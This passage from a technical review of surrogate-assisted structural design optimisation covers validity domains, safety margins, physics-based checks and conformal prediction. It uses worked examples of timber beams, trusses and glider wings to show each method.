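The method of Grontas and colleagues requires the permitted outputs to form a convex set, in which every point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. Stock sizes do not meet this condition, because suppliers do not sell the depths in between. When a bridge's joint positions and force densities are both unknown, its equilibrium equations do not meet it either, because they multiply the unknowns together. Bleker and colleagues therefore had to use an iterative optimisation.

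Projection is also unsuitable for a limit that a design may fail to meet. Correcting predicted reactions towards balance makes sense because the true reactions always balance. But a beam's true sag can exceed a 20 mm limit, and lowering the predicted sag to 20 mm would only hide the failure. The beam itself has to change, as the ship's plates did when Bagazinski and colleagues used the rule equations to repair their designs.

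### Grammars that build only permitted structures

A design grammar is a set of rules for adding or replacing parts. If the starting structure is admissible and every rule preserves admissibility, the finished structure will also be admissible. A grammar can also limit designs to stock sizes. For example, if its rules include only 360 and 400 mm beams, no design can contain a 380 mm beam.

*Automatic generation of diverse equilibrium structures through shape grammars and graphic statics* (Lee, Mueller and Fivet, 2016) gives eight such rules for flat structures made of pin-jointed bars. The user specifies the loads and support reactions, and a temporary force balances each unfinished joint. Each rule replaces a temporary force with bars and new joints, and adds temporary forces to balance the new joints. The program applies rules at random, then closes the structure so that no temporary forces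 remain. The forces balance at every step, so the designer doesn't need a separate analysis to confirm equilibrium.

Many balanced structures are still impractical. In *AI-guided generation of reticular structures by integrating reinforcement learning with shape grammars*, Rajasekar, Lee and colleagues (2024) show examples with joints outside the site boundary and overlapping bars. They trained a program to choose shape-grammar rules, rewarding it for designs that avoid these faults. The rewards work like a soft constraint, so the faults can still occur.

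*Mastering truss structure optimization with tree search* (Garayalde, Rosafalco and colleagues, 2024) used a grammar that builds trusses from triangles. One rule connects a new joint to the existing truss, and the other removes an existing bar before connecting the new joint. Both keep the truss statically determinate, meaning that equilibrium alone fixes the force in every bar, whereas it could not fix the reactions of the two-span beam.

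The team searched for the truss with the smallest maximum displacement within a limit on volume. In three of six test cases, the search found the best truss in all ten runs. In the other three, it found trusses that were, on average, better than at least 99.9% of the possible designs. The grammar cannot predict displacements, so the search needed about 100 to 10,000 finite element analyses per case.

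*Physics-Data Structural Optimization*, by Torzoni, Rosafalco and Corigliano, describes these rules as encoding "engineering feasibility", but the rules do not cover stress or buckling. They also exclude some good designs. A statically determinate truss has no spare bars, so losing any one turns it into a mechanism that can move freely. To survive such a loss, a truss needs extra bars, which this grammar does not allow.

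Lee, Mueller and Fivet also leave out buckling, so a structure whose forces balance can still be far too weak. In the two-bar example, changing both force densities from 2 to −2 kN/m moves the joint from 3 m below the supports to 3 m above them. The forces still balance, but each 5 m bar now carries 10 kN in compression instead of tension. A steel rod 20 mm in diameter easily carries 10 kN in tension, at a stress of about 32 MPa, but a 5 m length with pinned ends would buckle under about 0.65 kN of compression. Lee and colleagues suggest that, once the user has chosen a material and cross-section, each rule could limit a bar's length according to its force. For this rod under 10 kN of compression, the limit would be about 1.3 m, before any safety margin.

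## How can the search be confined to designs the model can judge?

Building a physical rule into a model does not make the model accurate, so engineers may also need to restrict how an optimiser uses its predictions. They can do this with two additions to the optimisation problem:

minimise c(x) subject to ĝⱼ(x) + k·sⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j, with x inside V

V is the validity domain, the part of the design space in which the engineer trusts the model. The margin k·sⱼ(x) is the estimated error of the predicted constraint, sⱼ(x), multiplied by a number k that the engineer chooses. The validity domain protects against large errors far from the training data, and the margin protects against ordinary errors close to it.

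A design inside the validity domain can still be infeasible. The 382 mm timber beam, for example, fails even though it is well inside a training range of 300 to 600 mm.

### The convex hull as a list of constraints

The simplest validity domain is a box, with an upper and lower limit for each variable. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that most earlier studies used one. A box works well if the training samples fill it, but real data often leave parts of it empty. The engine with negative emissions was inside its box, and that team responded by restricting the search to the convex hull of the data.

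Suppose the training data contain only three timber beams, with widths and depths of 100 × 300, 100 × 500 and 200 × 500 mm. Their hull is a triangle, which three linear constraints describe:

b ≥ 100, d ≤ 500, 2b − d + 100 ≤ 0

A beam of 190 × 320 mm is within the range of both variables, but it breaks the third constraint, which requires a depth of at least 480 mm at that width.

With many variables, a hull can have too many faces to list. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, instead require the new design to be a weighted average of the training designs xᵢ:

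x = Σλᵢxᵢ, with Σλᵢ = 1 and every λᵢ ≥ 0

This adds one variable λᵢ for each training design, but all the new constraints are linear.

The team tested the hull on a problem outside engineering, choosing the cheapest food-aid basket that people would still find palatable. A simulator gave the true palatability of any basket on a scale from 0 to 1, so the team could measure the models' errors on the baskets that the optimiser chose. For a model made of many decision trees, the typical error was 0.08 on held-out baskets and 0.50 on optimised ones. Keeping the search inside the hull cut the error on optimised baskets to 0.13. For a neural network, the typical error was 0.03 on held-out baskets, 0.23 on optimised ones and 0.03 on those optimised inside the hull. The hull also slowed the search, raising the average time for the tree model from half a second to a minute.

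### Empty regions inside the hull

A convex hull contains every blend of the training designs, including blends that resemble none of them, such as the earlier bridge with its pier in the middle of the road.

Schweidtmann and colleagues studied this problem using eight artificial datasets with two variables. They trained a small neural network on each dataset to imitate a known function, then searched for the point with the lowest prediction. In one dataset, the points formed a banana shape, and a search confined to their convex hull ended in the empty space beside the banana. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about +3.3.

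The team compared the hull with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around the data from valid examples only. The table shows the network's error at the chosen point for the five datasets where the two methods gave clearly different results.

| Shape of the data | Error with hull | Error with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two separate circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
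| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The plain box has no hole, but noise had scattered a few points beyond its edges, and the hull stretched to include them.

Schweidtmann and colleagues propose testing the data for holes and separate clusters, and using the convex hull if there are none. But their test cannot detect a dented outline, and it found no holes or separate clusters in the banana or the plain box. An engineer who followed the procedure would therefore have used the hull in two of the three cases where it performed worst.

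Another remedy is to divide the data into clusters and require the design to be inside the hull of one cluster. In the food-aid problem, Maragno and colleagues found that using 50 clusters raised the cost by less than 0.25% on average. It also cut the computing time by 89%, because separate processors could search the clusters at the same time.

### Boundaries that follow the data

The one-class support vector machine adds a single constraint:

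Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ

Each term measures how close the new design x is to a training design xᵢ, and the sum has to reach a threshold ρ. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold, and most of the weights are zero. The engineer chooses γ, and a larger value makes the boundary follow the data more tightly. The engineer also sets the largest share of training designs that may fall outside the boundary (3% in these tests), so a few stray points do not stretch it as they stretch a hull.

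This constraint is hard for an optimiser to handle because the sum can have many peaks and valleys. Schweidtmann and colleagues reformulated the problem and solved each of their two-variable cases in under a second, whereas the usual formulation took minutes.

*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different classifier, the isolation forest. Each tree repeatedly picks a variable at random and splits the data at a random value. In a dataset of mostly 300 to 600 mm deep beams, a 900 mm deep beam is soon separated from the others, while a typical beam takes many splits. The constraint excludes any design that reaches the end of its branch within a set number of splits in any tree. The limit was five or six splits in the paper's tests.

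The team compared several validity domains on 210 test problems with two to ten variables and known optima. The unrestricted search's result differed from the true optimum, and the first column of results shows how much of that gap each domain closed on average. The second column shows the average reduction in prediction error at the chosen point.

| Validity domain | Gap to true optimum closed | Reduction in prediction error |
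|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73% | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 62% | 75% |
| Convex hull | 44% | 50% |

Restricting the search usually led to truly better results, because many of the excluded points only appeared good. The unrestricted search beat the search restricted by the isolation forest in just 15 of the 210 problems. However, the surrogates were poor, and none of the three types had an average R² above 0.45 on any test function. With an accurate surrogate, restricting the search would have less room to improve the results.

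The isolation forest was also much faster than the support vector machine in these tests, but it can be slow. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, left it out of a test with five and ten variables because each run took hours, while the hull took seconds.

### Adding the prediction to the hull

Zhu and Burer propose a hull that covers the results of the training designs as well as their variables. Each training design is a point (x, y, c), where x is its variables, y its simulated response and c its cost. A new design is admissible only if the point formed by its variables, predicted response and cost lies inside the hull of these points. In its strict form, the method uses only training designs that meet the constraints.

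The timber beam shows how the extended hull can expose a bad prediction. The penalised network in the earlier example was exact at the training depths, which were 10 mm apart, but at 384 mm it predicted a sag of 19.9 mm instead of 21.3 mm. An ordinary hull of the training depths runs from 300 to 600 mm, so it includes this beam. In the extended hull, no blend of training beams falls below the straight line between the training points at 380 mm (22.0 mm of sag) and 390 mm (20.3 mm). At 384 mm this line is at 21.3 mm, so the extended hull excludes the prediction of 19.9 mm.

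The extended hull also excludes some good designs. The true sag curve dips slightly below the straight lines between training points, so even an exact prediction for a 393 mm beam is outside the hull. The optimiser therefore returns the 400 mm beam, which uses 2% more timber than the optimum. For this reason, Zhu and Burer also test an enlarged hull that includes points a short distance outside the original.

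In one test, a network had to learn a limit on the distance from a central point. The table gives median results over 100 runs, relative to those for a box.

| Variables | Validity domain | Constraint violation | Difference from true optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Box | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Ordinary hull | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Extended hull | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | Extended hull, enlarged by 5% | 0 | 0.86 |
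| 10 | Box | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | Ordinary hull | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 10 | Extended hull | 0 | 1.22 |
| 10 | Extended hull, enlarged by 5% | 0 | 0.77 |

With five variables, the ordinary hull removed only a tenth of the violation. The extended hull removed all of it, but the objective ended up twice as far from its true optimum as with the box. The test setup gave the extended hull an advantage, because the permitted region was convex and the hull was built only from points that had passed. Zhu and Burer report the same trends with the failed points included.

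The trade-off was worse in a pricing problem with a cap on total demand. The violation with the extended hull was 11% of that with the box, compared with 99% for the ordinary hull. But the objective with the extended hull was almost 11 times as far from the true optimum as with the box.

### Many design variables

A common objection to hulls is that they exclude nearly every new design when there are many variables. Zhu and Burer attribute this objection to a 2021 paper by Balestriero and colleagues, which argues that with about 100 variables or more, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of existing samples.

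When there are many variables, even a new design of the same kind as the training designs usually falls outside their hull. Suppose each of n variables varies independently, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. A new design is then typically √n away from the average design, and it can be inside the hull only if at least one training design reaches as far in the same direction. Along any one direction, the furthest of 300 training designs is typically about 2.9 from the average. With 15 variables, as in the girder study, a new design is typically 3.9 away, which puts it outside the hull. For one training design to reach as far as a typical new design, it would take more than 10,000 training designs with 15 variables and about 10²³ with 100.

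One reply is that a design just outside the hull may still be close to the data, and that models with many inputs often predict well there. Maragno and colleagues therefore enlarge the hull by a distance ε:

x = Σλᵢxᵢ + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ ε

In a simplified food-aid problem, a larger distance ε lowered the cost, and true palatability stayed close to the required 0.5 when ε was below 0.25. The right distance depends on the problem, and the team could measure it only because they had a simulator to check against.

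Another reply is that an optimiser needs only one good design inside the hull, even if most designs are outside. Zhu and Burer tested a function of 20 variables with at most 1,500 training points. Compared with limiting the search to a box, using the ordinary hull cut the median prediction error at the chosen point to 9% of its value, and using the extended hull cut it to 1%. But they had scattered the training points around the true optimum, which put the answer in the middle of the hull. The lightest structure is more often at the edge of the data, where a hull is most likely to exclude it.

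Correlation between variables also weakens the objection. If deeper girders in the data always have thicker webs, the designs vary in fewer independent directions than there are variables. A new design that follows the same pattern is then more likely to fall inside the region the data spans.

### Trust only where the design will operate

A surrogate may predict how a design behaves under many conditions, but the finished product meets only a few of them. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this to avoid an unnecessarily strict validity domain when optimising the wing of a small glider together with its flight path. A neural network predicts the lift and drag of a wing section at each airspeed and angle to the airflow, and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1.

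After every change to the wing, the program recalculates the wing's best flight path and requires a confidence of at least 0.6 at the speeds and angles along that path and at others close to them. Requiring high confidence at every speed and angle would exclude good wings because of conditions they never meet. Choosing the conditions in advance could miss some that matter, since each wing has a different best flight path.

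The team ran the shortest-landing task with and without this constraint. Without it, the predicted landing objective was 17% lower, but the confidence fell almost to zero and the upper surface of the wing crossed the lower one. XFoil, the simulator which supplied the network's training data, failed at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, and the network's median error at the remaining conditions was 13%. With the constraint, the confidence was 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

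For a building or bridge, the corresponding conditions would be the load cases it has to carry. Codes fix most of these in advance, so the method may help less than it does with a glider. It could still help where the loads depend on the design, as wind loads on a tower depend on its shape.

### A margin on the predicted limit

To set a suitable margin, the engineer needs an estimate of the surrogate's error at the chosen design, which Kriging provides with each prediction. Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, give the formulas for the predicted value m and its variance s²:

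m(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹y

s²(x) = k(x,x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ

Here y lists the simulated results, K contains the modelled similarity between the results of each pair of training designs, and kₓ contains the modelled similarity between the new design's result and that of each training design. The standard deviation s is zero at a training design if the data have no noise, and it grows with distance from the data. A margin of k·s therefore also makes the optimiser less likely to move far outside the training distribution.

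The simulated results y do not appear in the formula for s². They affect s² only through the similarity function k, which the software fits to them. If a coarse mesh makes every simulated sag 8% too low, s does not reveal the error.

Suppose the surrogate that underestimates the timber beam's sag by 8% also reports a standard deviation equal to 5% of its prediction. The optimiser then has to satisfy

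0.92 × (1 + 0.05k) × true sag ≤ 20 mm

The table shows the beam it chooses, in whole millimetres, and what happens if the surrogate reports a standard deviation of only 2%.

| k | Depth, reported 5% (mm) | True sag (mm) | Depth, reported 2% (mm) | True sag (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 382 | 21.6 | 382 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 388 | 20.6 | 384 | 21.3 |
| 2 | 394 | 19.7 | 387 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 400 | 18.8 | 389 | 20.5 |

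A margin of two standard deviations is enough if the reported standard deviation is 5%, but even three are too few if it is 2%. An unnecessary margin wastes material. If the surrogate were exact but the reported standard deviation were still 5%, setting k = 2 would lead to a 405 mm beam, which uses 3% more timber than the optimum.

A margin also makes the optimiser less likely to select designs that appear feasible only because of model error. In the earlier example of ten lightweight designs that each break a limit by one standard deviation, the chance that at least one appears feasible is 82% without a margin. With k = 2, a design appears feasible only if the model errs in its favour by at least three standard deviations, and the chance falls to 1.3%. It rises to 21% if the true errors are twice as large as the model reports. With 1,000 such designs, it is 74% even if the reported errors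 are correct.

### A minimum probability of feasibility

An engineer can instead set a minimum probability p that the design is feasible. If the error is normally distributed, this is the same constraint in another form:

Φ(−ĝ(x)/s(x)) ≥ p is equivalent to ĝ(x) + Φ⁻¹(p)·s(x) ≤ 0

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so k = 2 corresponds to a probability of 97.7%.

Constrained Bayesian optimisation, which Røstum and colleagues used for their girder, can favour a design with a low probability of feasibility if its expected saving is large. That is reasonable if the next step is to simulate the candidate, since a wrong guess wastes only one simulation. If nobody will simulate the design, it is safer to require a fixed minimum probability of feasibility.

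The minimum should apply to all the constraints together. If nine constraints are active and each has a 97.7% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all nine is only 81% if the errors are independent. Raising this joint chance to 95% requires k ≈ 2.5 for each constraint.

Some classifiers output a probability of feasibility directly. Maragno and colleagues call 0.5 a natural threshold, because a design above it is more likely feasible than not. For a structural limit, that threshold would accept a design with an almost even chance of violating the limit.

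A margin can also be set by training several models on different random samples of the data and requiring a chosen share of them to predict that the constraint is met. In a test on food baskets with 25 decision trees, requiring all the trees to agree instead of half raised the basket's cost by 2.5% and its predicted palatability by 20.8%, but its true palatability by only 11.3%. Disagreement between models also cannot reveal an error they all share, such as one caused by the solver that produced their training data.

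### How large a margin does it take?

Luneau (2024), in *Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method*, measured how a violation shrinks as the margin grows. The task was to distribute two materials over a heated square plate, using as little of the better conductor as possible while keeping a measure of thermal energy below a limit. The plate had 512 elements, each with its own mixture of the materials. The surrogate was a straight line, fitted to 50 samples, that predicted the energy from one weighted sum of the 512 mixture values.

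Luneau made the surrogate conservative by adding a constant to its training data, which shifted the predictions upward. The constant depended on a target probability that the surrogate would overestimate the energy of a random design. The table gives the volume of the better conductor, out of a possible 4.

| Target probability | Margin (% of limit) | Violation of the true limit | Volume used |
|---|---|---|---|
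| No margin | 0 | 10.25% | 1.23 |
| 99.9% | 5.2 | 4.12% | 1.53 |
| 99.99% | 6.9 | 2.62% | 1.63 |
| 99.999% | 8.7 | 0.19% | 1.75 |
| 99.9999% | 10.3 | 0 | 1.87 |

The true optimum, which Luneau found without a surrogate, has a volume of 1.60. The only feasible design in the table uses 17% more material than that. The designs with volumes of 1.63 and 1.75 also use more material than the optimum but still exceed the limit. The surrogate did not lead the search to the best places for the material, and a margin cannot correct that.

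The 4% violation occurred despite a nominal probability of 99.9%, partly because 50 samples are far too few to measure so small a chance of error. The samples were also unlike the designs that the optimiser chose. Luneau drew each of the 512 values at random between 0 and 1, so the values average out and nearly every sample has a volume between 1.85 and 2.15. The true optimum has a volume far below that range. To base the margin on relevant errors, an engineer would have to simulate some designs with volumes near 1.6 and measure the surrogate's error on them.

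## Which checks reveal an infeasible design without a full analysis?

Before running a full analysis, an engineer can run quicker checks on the optimiser's design. The simplest need only the drawing. Others need the surrogate's predictions, a second model, or simulated designs kept out of training.

The checks also differ in what failing them proves. A design that breaks a rule on its dimensions is infeasible. If the predicted forces do not balance, the prediction is wrong, but the design may still be sound. If a design is only unlike the training data, the design may be sound and the prediction may be right.

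### Rules that depend only on dimensions

A program can check bar spacing, minimum reinforcement, stock sizes, the volume of a concrete mix and the connections between parts directly from the design, usually in milliseconds, so there is no reason to leave these rules to a surrogate. Failing such a check proves that the design is infeasible, provided that the program applies the rule correctly. All 174 ship holds that failed in the study by Bagazinski and colleagues broke rules that a program could check this way.

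These checks can also catch a type of failure that the optimisation problem left out. The 12.5 mm plank is 96 times as deep as it is wide, so it would fail a simple limit on that ratio. If the limit is a rule of thumb and not a code requirement, exceeding it is only a reason to calculate the buckling load.

Dimensions alone seldom show how a structure responds to load. The 382 mm timber beam would pass any rule on size or proportion. An engineer could calculate its sag by hand, but few real structures are simple enough for that.

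### Balance and the energy norm

If a surrogate predicts forces, the engineer can add them up and compare the total with the load. In the two-span beam example, the raw reactions fail this check, but the corrected ones pass because they balance the load, even though they are still wrong.

A stronger test is possible if the surrogate predicts the displacement of every point. In a linear elastic finite element model, the true displacements U satisfy KU = F, where K is the stiffness matrix and F the loads. For a prediction u, the residual F − Ku gives the unbalanced force at each point. It is zero only for the exact solution, but its size is hard to interpret. Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, recommend measuring the error in the energy norm instead:

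‖u − U‖ₖ = √((u − U)ᵀK(u − U))

The square of this norm is twice the energy the structure would store if it deformed by the error alone. The norm therefore reflects errors in stress, which an ordinary measure of displacement error can miss.

Suppose a beam's true shape is a half sine wave with 20 mm of sag at midspan, and a surrogate adds a 0.5 mm ripple with ten half-waves. The displacement error is only 2.5%, but bending stress depends on curvature, which grows with the square of the number of half-waves. The ripple's stress is therefore 0.025 × 10² = 2.5 times the true stress, and the energy-norm error is 250%.

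Cao and Song also found that one network can predict displacements more accurately than another but stresses far less accurately. They trained networks on 1,024 solid blocks with up to three cavities. One network had an average error of 1.7% in displacement and 30% in von Mises stress, which engineers compare with a metal's yield strength. Another, trained to minimise energy, had errors of 3.0% in displacement and 5.5% in stress.

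Calculating the energy-norm error requires the true solution, but the potential energy of a prediction does not:

Π(u) = ½uᵀKu − Fᵀu

The potential energy Π(u) of a predicted displacement u exceeds its minimum, Π(U), at the true displacement U, by half the squared energy-norm error. A structure that does not move has zero potential energy. If Π(u) is positive, the prediction therefore has a larger energy-norm error than a prediction of no movement.

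The test flags the ten-wave ripple but misses a 0.5 mm ripple with five half-waves, although its stress error is still about 63%. In Cao and Song's tests on new blocks, the two networks trained on displacement error failed the energy test in 340 and 237 of 8,232 cases. On an earlier set of blocks, the typical prediction from one of these networks had an energy-norm error of about 50%, which the test does not detect.

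The same quantities also give the best scale factor for a prediction, c = Fᵀu / (uᵀKu). If a surrogate predicts the timber beam's whole deflected shape 8% too small, c is 1/0.92, and rescaling raises the predicted sag of the 382 mm beam from 19.9 to 21.6 mm, which reveals the failure. But rescaling can be dangerous if the predicted shape is wrong. For the beam with the ten-wave ripple, c is about 0.14, which would cut the predicted sag from the correct 20 mm to 2.8 mm. Sending a flagged prediction back to the solver is safer, as Cao and Song advise.

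The energy test does not always save much time over a full analysis, because a program first has to assemble the stiffness matrix K. For the blocks, assembly took about 0.9 seconds and solving the equations took another 1.2. On a finer mesh, assembly took 8 seconds and solving took 133, so the test saved far more time. The test applies only to linear elastic problems, and it cannot detect a mesh that is too coarse, because K comes from the same mesh.

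### Forces that an engineer can check by hand

In *A Strut and Tie Neural Network Surrogate for Failure-State Prediction*, Lamsal and Bhandari built a surrogate for D-regions, the parts of concrete structures where stress flows irregularly, such as deep beams and pile caps. Engineers often treat a D-region as a truss, with concrete struts in compression and steel ties in tension. The surrogate predicts both the load factor at failure (how many times the reference load the structure can carry) and the force in each strut and tie.

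Suppose a deep beam spans 4 m, carries 3,000 kN at midspan and contains a simple truss 2 m high. Each support carries 1,500 kN and the struts slope at 45°, so the tie also carries 1,500 kN. Four 32 mm bars with a yield strength of 500 MPa can carry about 1,610 kN, so the tie yields at a load factor of 1.07. If a surrogate predicts a load factor of 1.3, the tie would have to carry 1,950 kN, so the engineer can see without running the solver that the prediction is wrong for this truss.

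For test designs, the unbalanced force was only 1.2% to 1.8% of the applied load. The training did not penalise imbalance, but the network had learned from forces that balanced. When Lamsal and Bhandari removed the forces from the training, the imbalance rose to 37% to 61%, while the predicted load factors stayed almost as accurate.

In five laboratory tests of pier caps, the measured strength averaged 1.39 times the solver's prediction, and a surrogate trained on the solver was similarly conservative. Underestimating strength is on the safe side, but a balance check would not reveal this bias or an unsafe one that overestimated strength.

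Lamsal and Bhandari also report that in 420 tests the surrogate never classed a failing design as surviving, which they define as carrying three times the reference load, the highest load they analysed. No training label exceeds 3, so predictions near 3 probably tend to fall below it, and the surrogate classed 36 of the 86 survivors as failures. The result provides little information about errors near a load factor of 1, where an engineer decides whether a design is strong enough.

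### Small changes to the inputs

The perturbation test that Poudel and Kandel used to measure physics violations also works on a single design. For example, the penalised network's predicted sag dips to 19.9 mm at a depth of 384 mm. Adding 6 mm of depth raises the predicted sag to 20.3 mm. Extra depth cannot increase the real sag, so at least one of the two predictions is wrong. Adding 16 mm instead lowers the predicted sag to 18.8 mm, and the test misses the fault, so several step sizes are worth trying.

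The audit misses errors that neighbouring designs share, such as sag predictions that are all 8% too low.

### A second model as judge

Two different models may make different mistakes, so one can check the other. *Two-Stage Surrogate Modeling for Data-Driven Design Optimization* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, Husseini and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to design arrangements of fibres in composite materials. A first model, the "learner", shortlists candidates whose predicted property is close to a target. A second model, the "evaluator", calculates a 90% interval for each candidate, and the method accepts the first candidate whose interval contains the target.

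The learner alone produced two designs that missed their targets by a wide margin, and adding the evaluator eliminated both outliers. For some targets the evaluator rejected every candidate, so the method returned no design. An empty result is a useful warning, but it does not prove that no good design exists.

For a structural limit, the engineer should accept a design only if the evaluator's whole interval is below the limit. The acceptance test checks only that the interval contains the target, so it accepts more candidates when the evaluator is uncertain and its intervals are wider. If the evaluator predicts that a beam will sag between 17 and 23 mm, the interval contains 20 mm, but the beam may well exceed a 20 mm limit. Both models also learned from the same data, so they may share any error in it.

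### Distance from the training data

In *Beyond the training set*, Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) tested a way to detect designs unlike the training data, using virus shells for gene therapy. They ran 15-step searches from nine starting points and tested about 5,000 of the resulting designs in the laboratory. The surrogates had a low error on held-out data, but their error rose sharply as the searches went on. They had predicted that every shell would assemble properly, but most of those from later steps did not.

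The team trained a classifier to tell training examples from the optimiser's designs. If ρ is the classifier's probability that a design came from the optimiser, and it trained on equal numbers of both, then

ρ / (1 − ρ)

estimates how much more common such a design is among the optimiser's designs than in the training data. A ρ of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9. This score rose along with the surrogate's error, whereas disagreement among several surrogates was a poor guide to how far the search had strayed. Filtering designs by the classifier's score also led to better final choices than filtering by disagreement.

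The classifier needs a batch of the optimiser's designs, so the engineer has to save the search history. A high score is only a warning, because an unusual new design may still be good. The evidence comes from proteins, and structural designs may behave differently.

Lamsal and Bhandari tested a detector that flags a structural design when ten networks disagree unusually strongly about it. They simulated designs up to 30% beyond the training ranges, where R² fell from above 0.95 to between 0.36 and 0.70. Among the designs furthest outside the ranges, the detector caught only 36% to 64%, depending on the type of structure. Comparing each variable with its training range would have caught them all. More elaborate detectors are useful mainly for unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

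Like a validity domain, a distance detector misses errors close to the training data, such as the one behind the 382 mm timber beam.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out designs to build an interval with a stated coverage, the probability that it contains the true value. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the data or the form of the surrogate, as *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) explains. The engineer sets aside n designs with known results, called the calibration set, and sorts the surrogate's errors on them. For a coverage of 1 − α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

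k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Only underestimates matter for a sag limit, so the error here is the true sag minus the predicted sag. Suppose nine calibration beams have errors of −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 mm. For 90% coverage, k = (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9, so the margin is the ninth-smallest error, 0.9 mm. A beam with a predicted sag of 19.0 mm has an upper bound of 19.9 mm and passes. A beam with a predicted sag of 19.4 mm has an upper bound of 20.3 mm and needs further checking, although its true sag may be within the limit.

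If the new beam comes from the same source as the other nine, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The chance that its error is the largest is therefore one in ten, which leaves a 90% chance that it is not.

Higher coverage requires more calibration designs, at least 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. The coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With nine beams, about 13% of calibration sets give a bound whose true coverage is below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this weakness.

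Because the margin comes from known results, it can correct a surrogate whose predictions are always 8% too low, as long as the solver that produced those results is right. Engineers can also use the intervals to choose which designs to simulate. In *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026), the intervals help designers select cars close to an injury threshold for full simulation. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) builds the intervals into the optimisation.

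A design with several constraints needs joint prediction intervals, which are calibrated to contain all the true values at once. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2025) predicted 14 quantities for each wing. When each quantity had its own 95% interval, set separately, all 14 true values were inside their intervals for only 58% of test wings. Calibrating on each wing's largest scaled error among the 14 quantities raised this share to 94.7%.

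### Why the promise can fail after a search

The coverage applies to a design drawn in the same way as the calibration set. An optimiser breaks this condition because it favours designs that the surrogate's errors make look better than they are. Suppose ten unrelated beams have the same true sag, and each has a 90% chance of being within its upper bound. The optimiser picks the beam with the lowest predicted sag, which is the one that the surrogate underestimates most. This beam exceeds its bound if any of the ten exceed theirs, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Its coverage is therefore 35%, even though the calibration was correct.

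Raising the coverage for each beam to 99% would cut the chance of a miss to about 10%, but that takes at least 99 calibration designs. With 1,000 unrelated candidates, the same approach would need nearly 10,000 calibration designs.

The condition also fails if the search moves to unusual designs, even if it doesn't select among errors. When Fath Lipaei and colleagues tested their joint intervals on deliberately extreme wings, coverage fell from 94.7% to 73.8%. Widening the intervals for wings further from the training data raised coverage to 91.1% but made them 55% wider on average.

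The team states that its guarantee does not cover designs chosen by a search. It therefore compared 16,384 wings, kept those that were close to the training data and had intervals that met the limits, and simulated 20 of them at three speeds. The joint intervals contained the true values in 58 of 60 simulations, and all 20 wings met the limits checked. This is encouraging, but 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The team also chose many of the 20 for variety, which tested selection less severely than choosing 20 top-scoring designs would have.

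### Corrections for selection and shift

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) adapts conformal prediction to designs that depend on the trained model.

One correction gives more weight to calibration designs that resemble the optimiser's. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the conditions under which this restores the stated coverage. The engineer must know how much more common each design is in the search than in the calibration set, and the search must stay within the region that the calibration data covers. If the new beam in the earlier example has three times the weight of each calibration beam, the nine calibration beams have only 75% of the total weight. No finite margin then gives 90% coverage, so the engineer can tell that there is too little relevant data.

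In practice, the engineer has to estimate the weights, which is hard with many variables. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method for that case.

Other methods account for selection. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) builds intervals for the candidates selected, whereas many earlier methods guarantee coverage only on average over all possible winners. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong choices on a shortlist. With a limit of 10%, at most a tenth of the shortlisted designs would be infeasible on average. This helps an engineer who will simulate the whole shortlist, but it does not guarantee that any particular design is feasible.

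A more direct remedy is to calibrate on designs that the optimiser has returned. The engineer runs the same search for many similar projects, simulates the design returned for each, and uses the surrogate's errors on these designs as the calibration set. If the new project resembles the earlier ones, its returned design is exchangeable with theirs, and 19 earlier projects are enough for a 95% bound. The bound no longer applies if the engineer changes the search afterwards, for example by tightening a limit and running it again.

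The table lists the checks roughly in order of what they need.

| Check | Input needed | Fault caught | Fault missed | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on dimensions | The design and the rule | Wrong spacing, proportions or volume; loose parts | Excessive stress or sag | The design is infeasible |
| Force balance | Predicted forces and loads | Forces that do not add up | Balanced but wrong forces | The prediction is wrong |
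| Sign of the energy | Predicted displacements, stiffness matrix and loads | Energy-norm errors above 100% | Smaller errors; a coarse mesh | The prediction is wrong |
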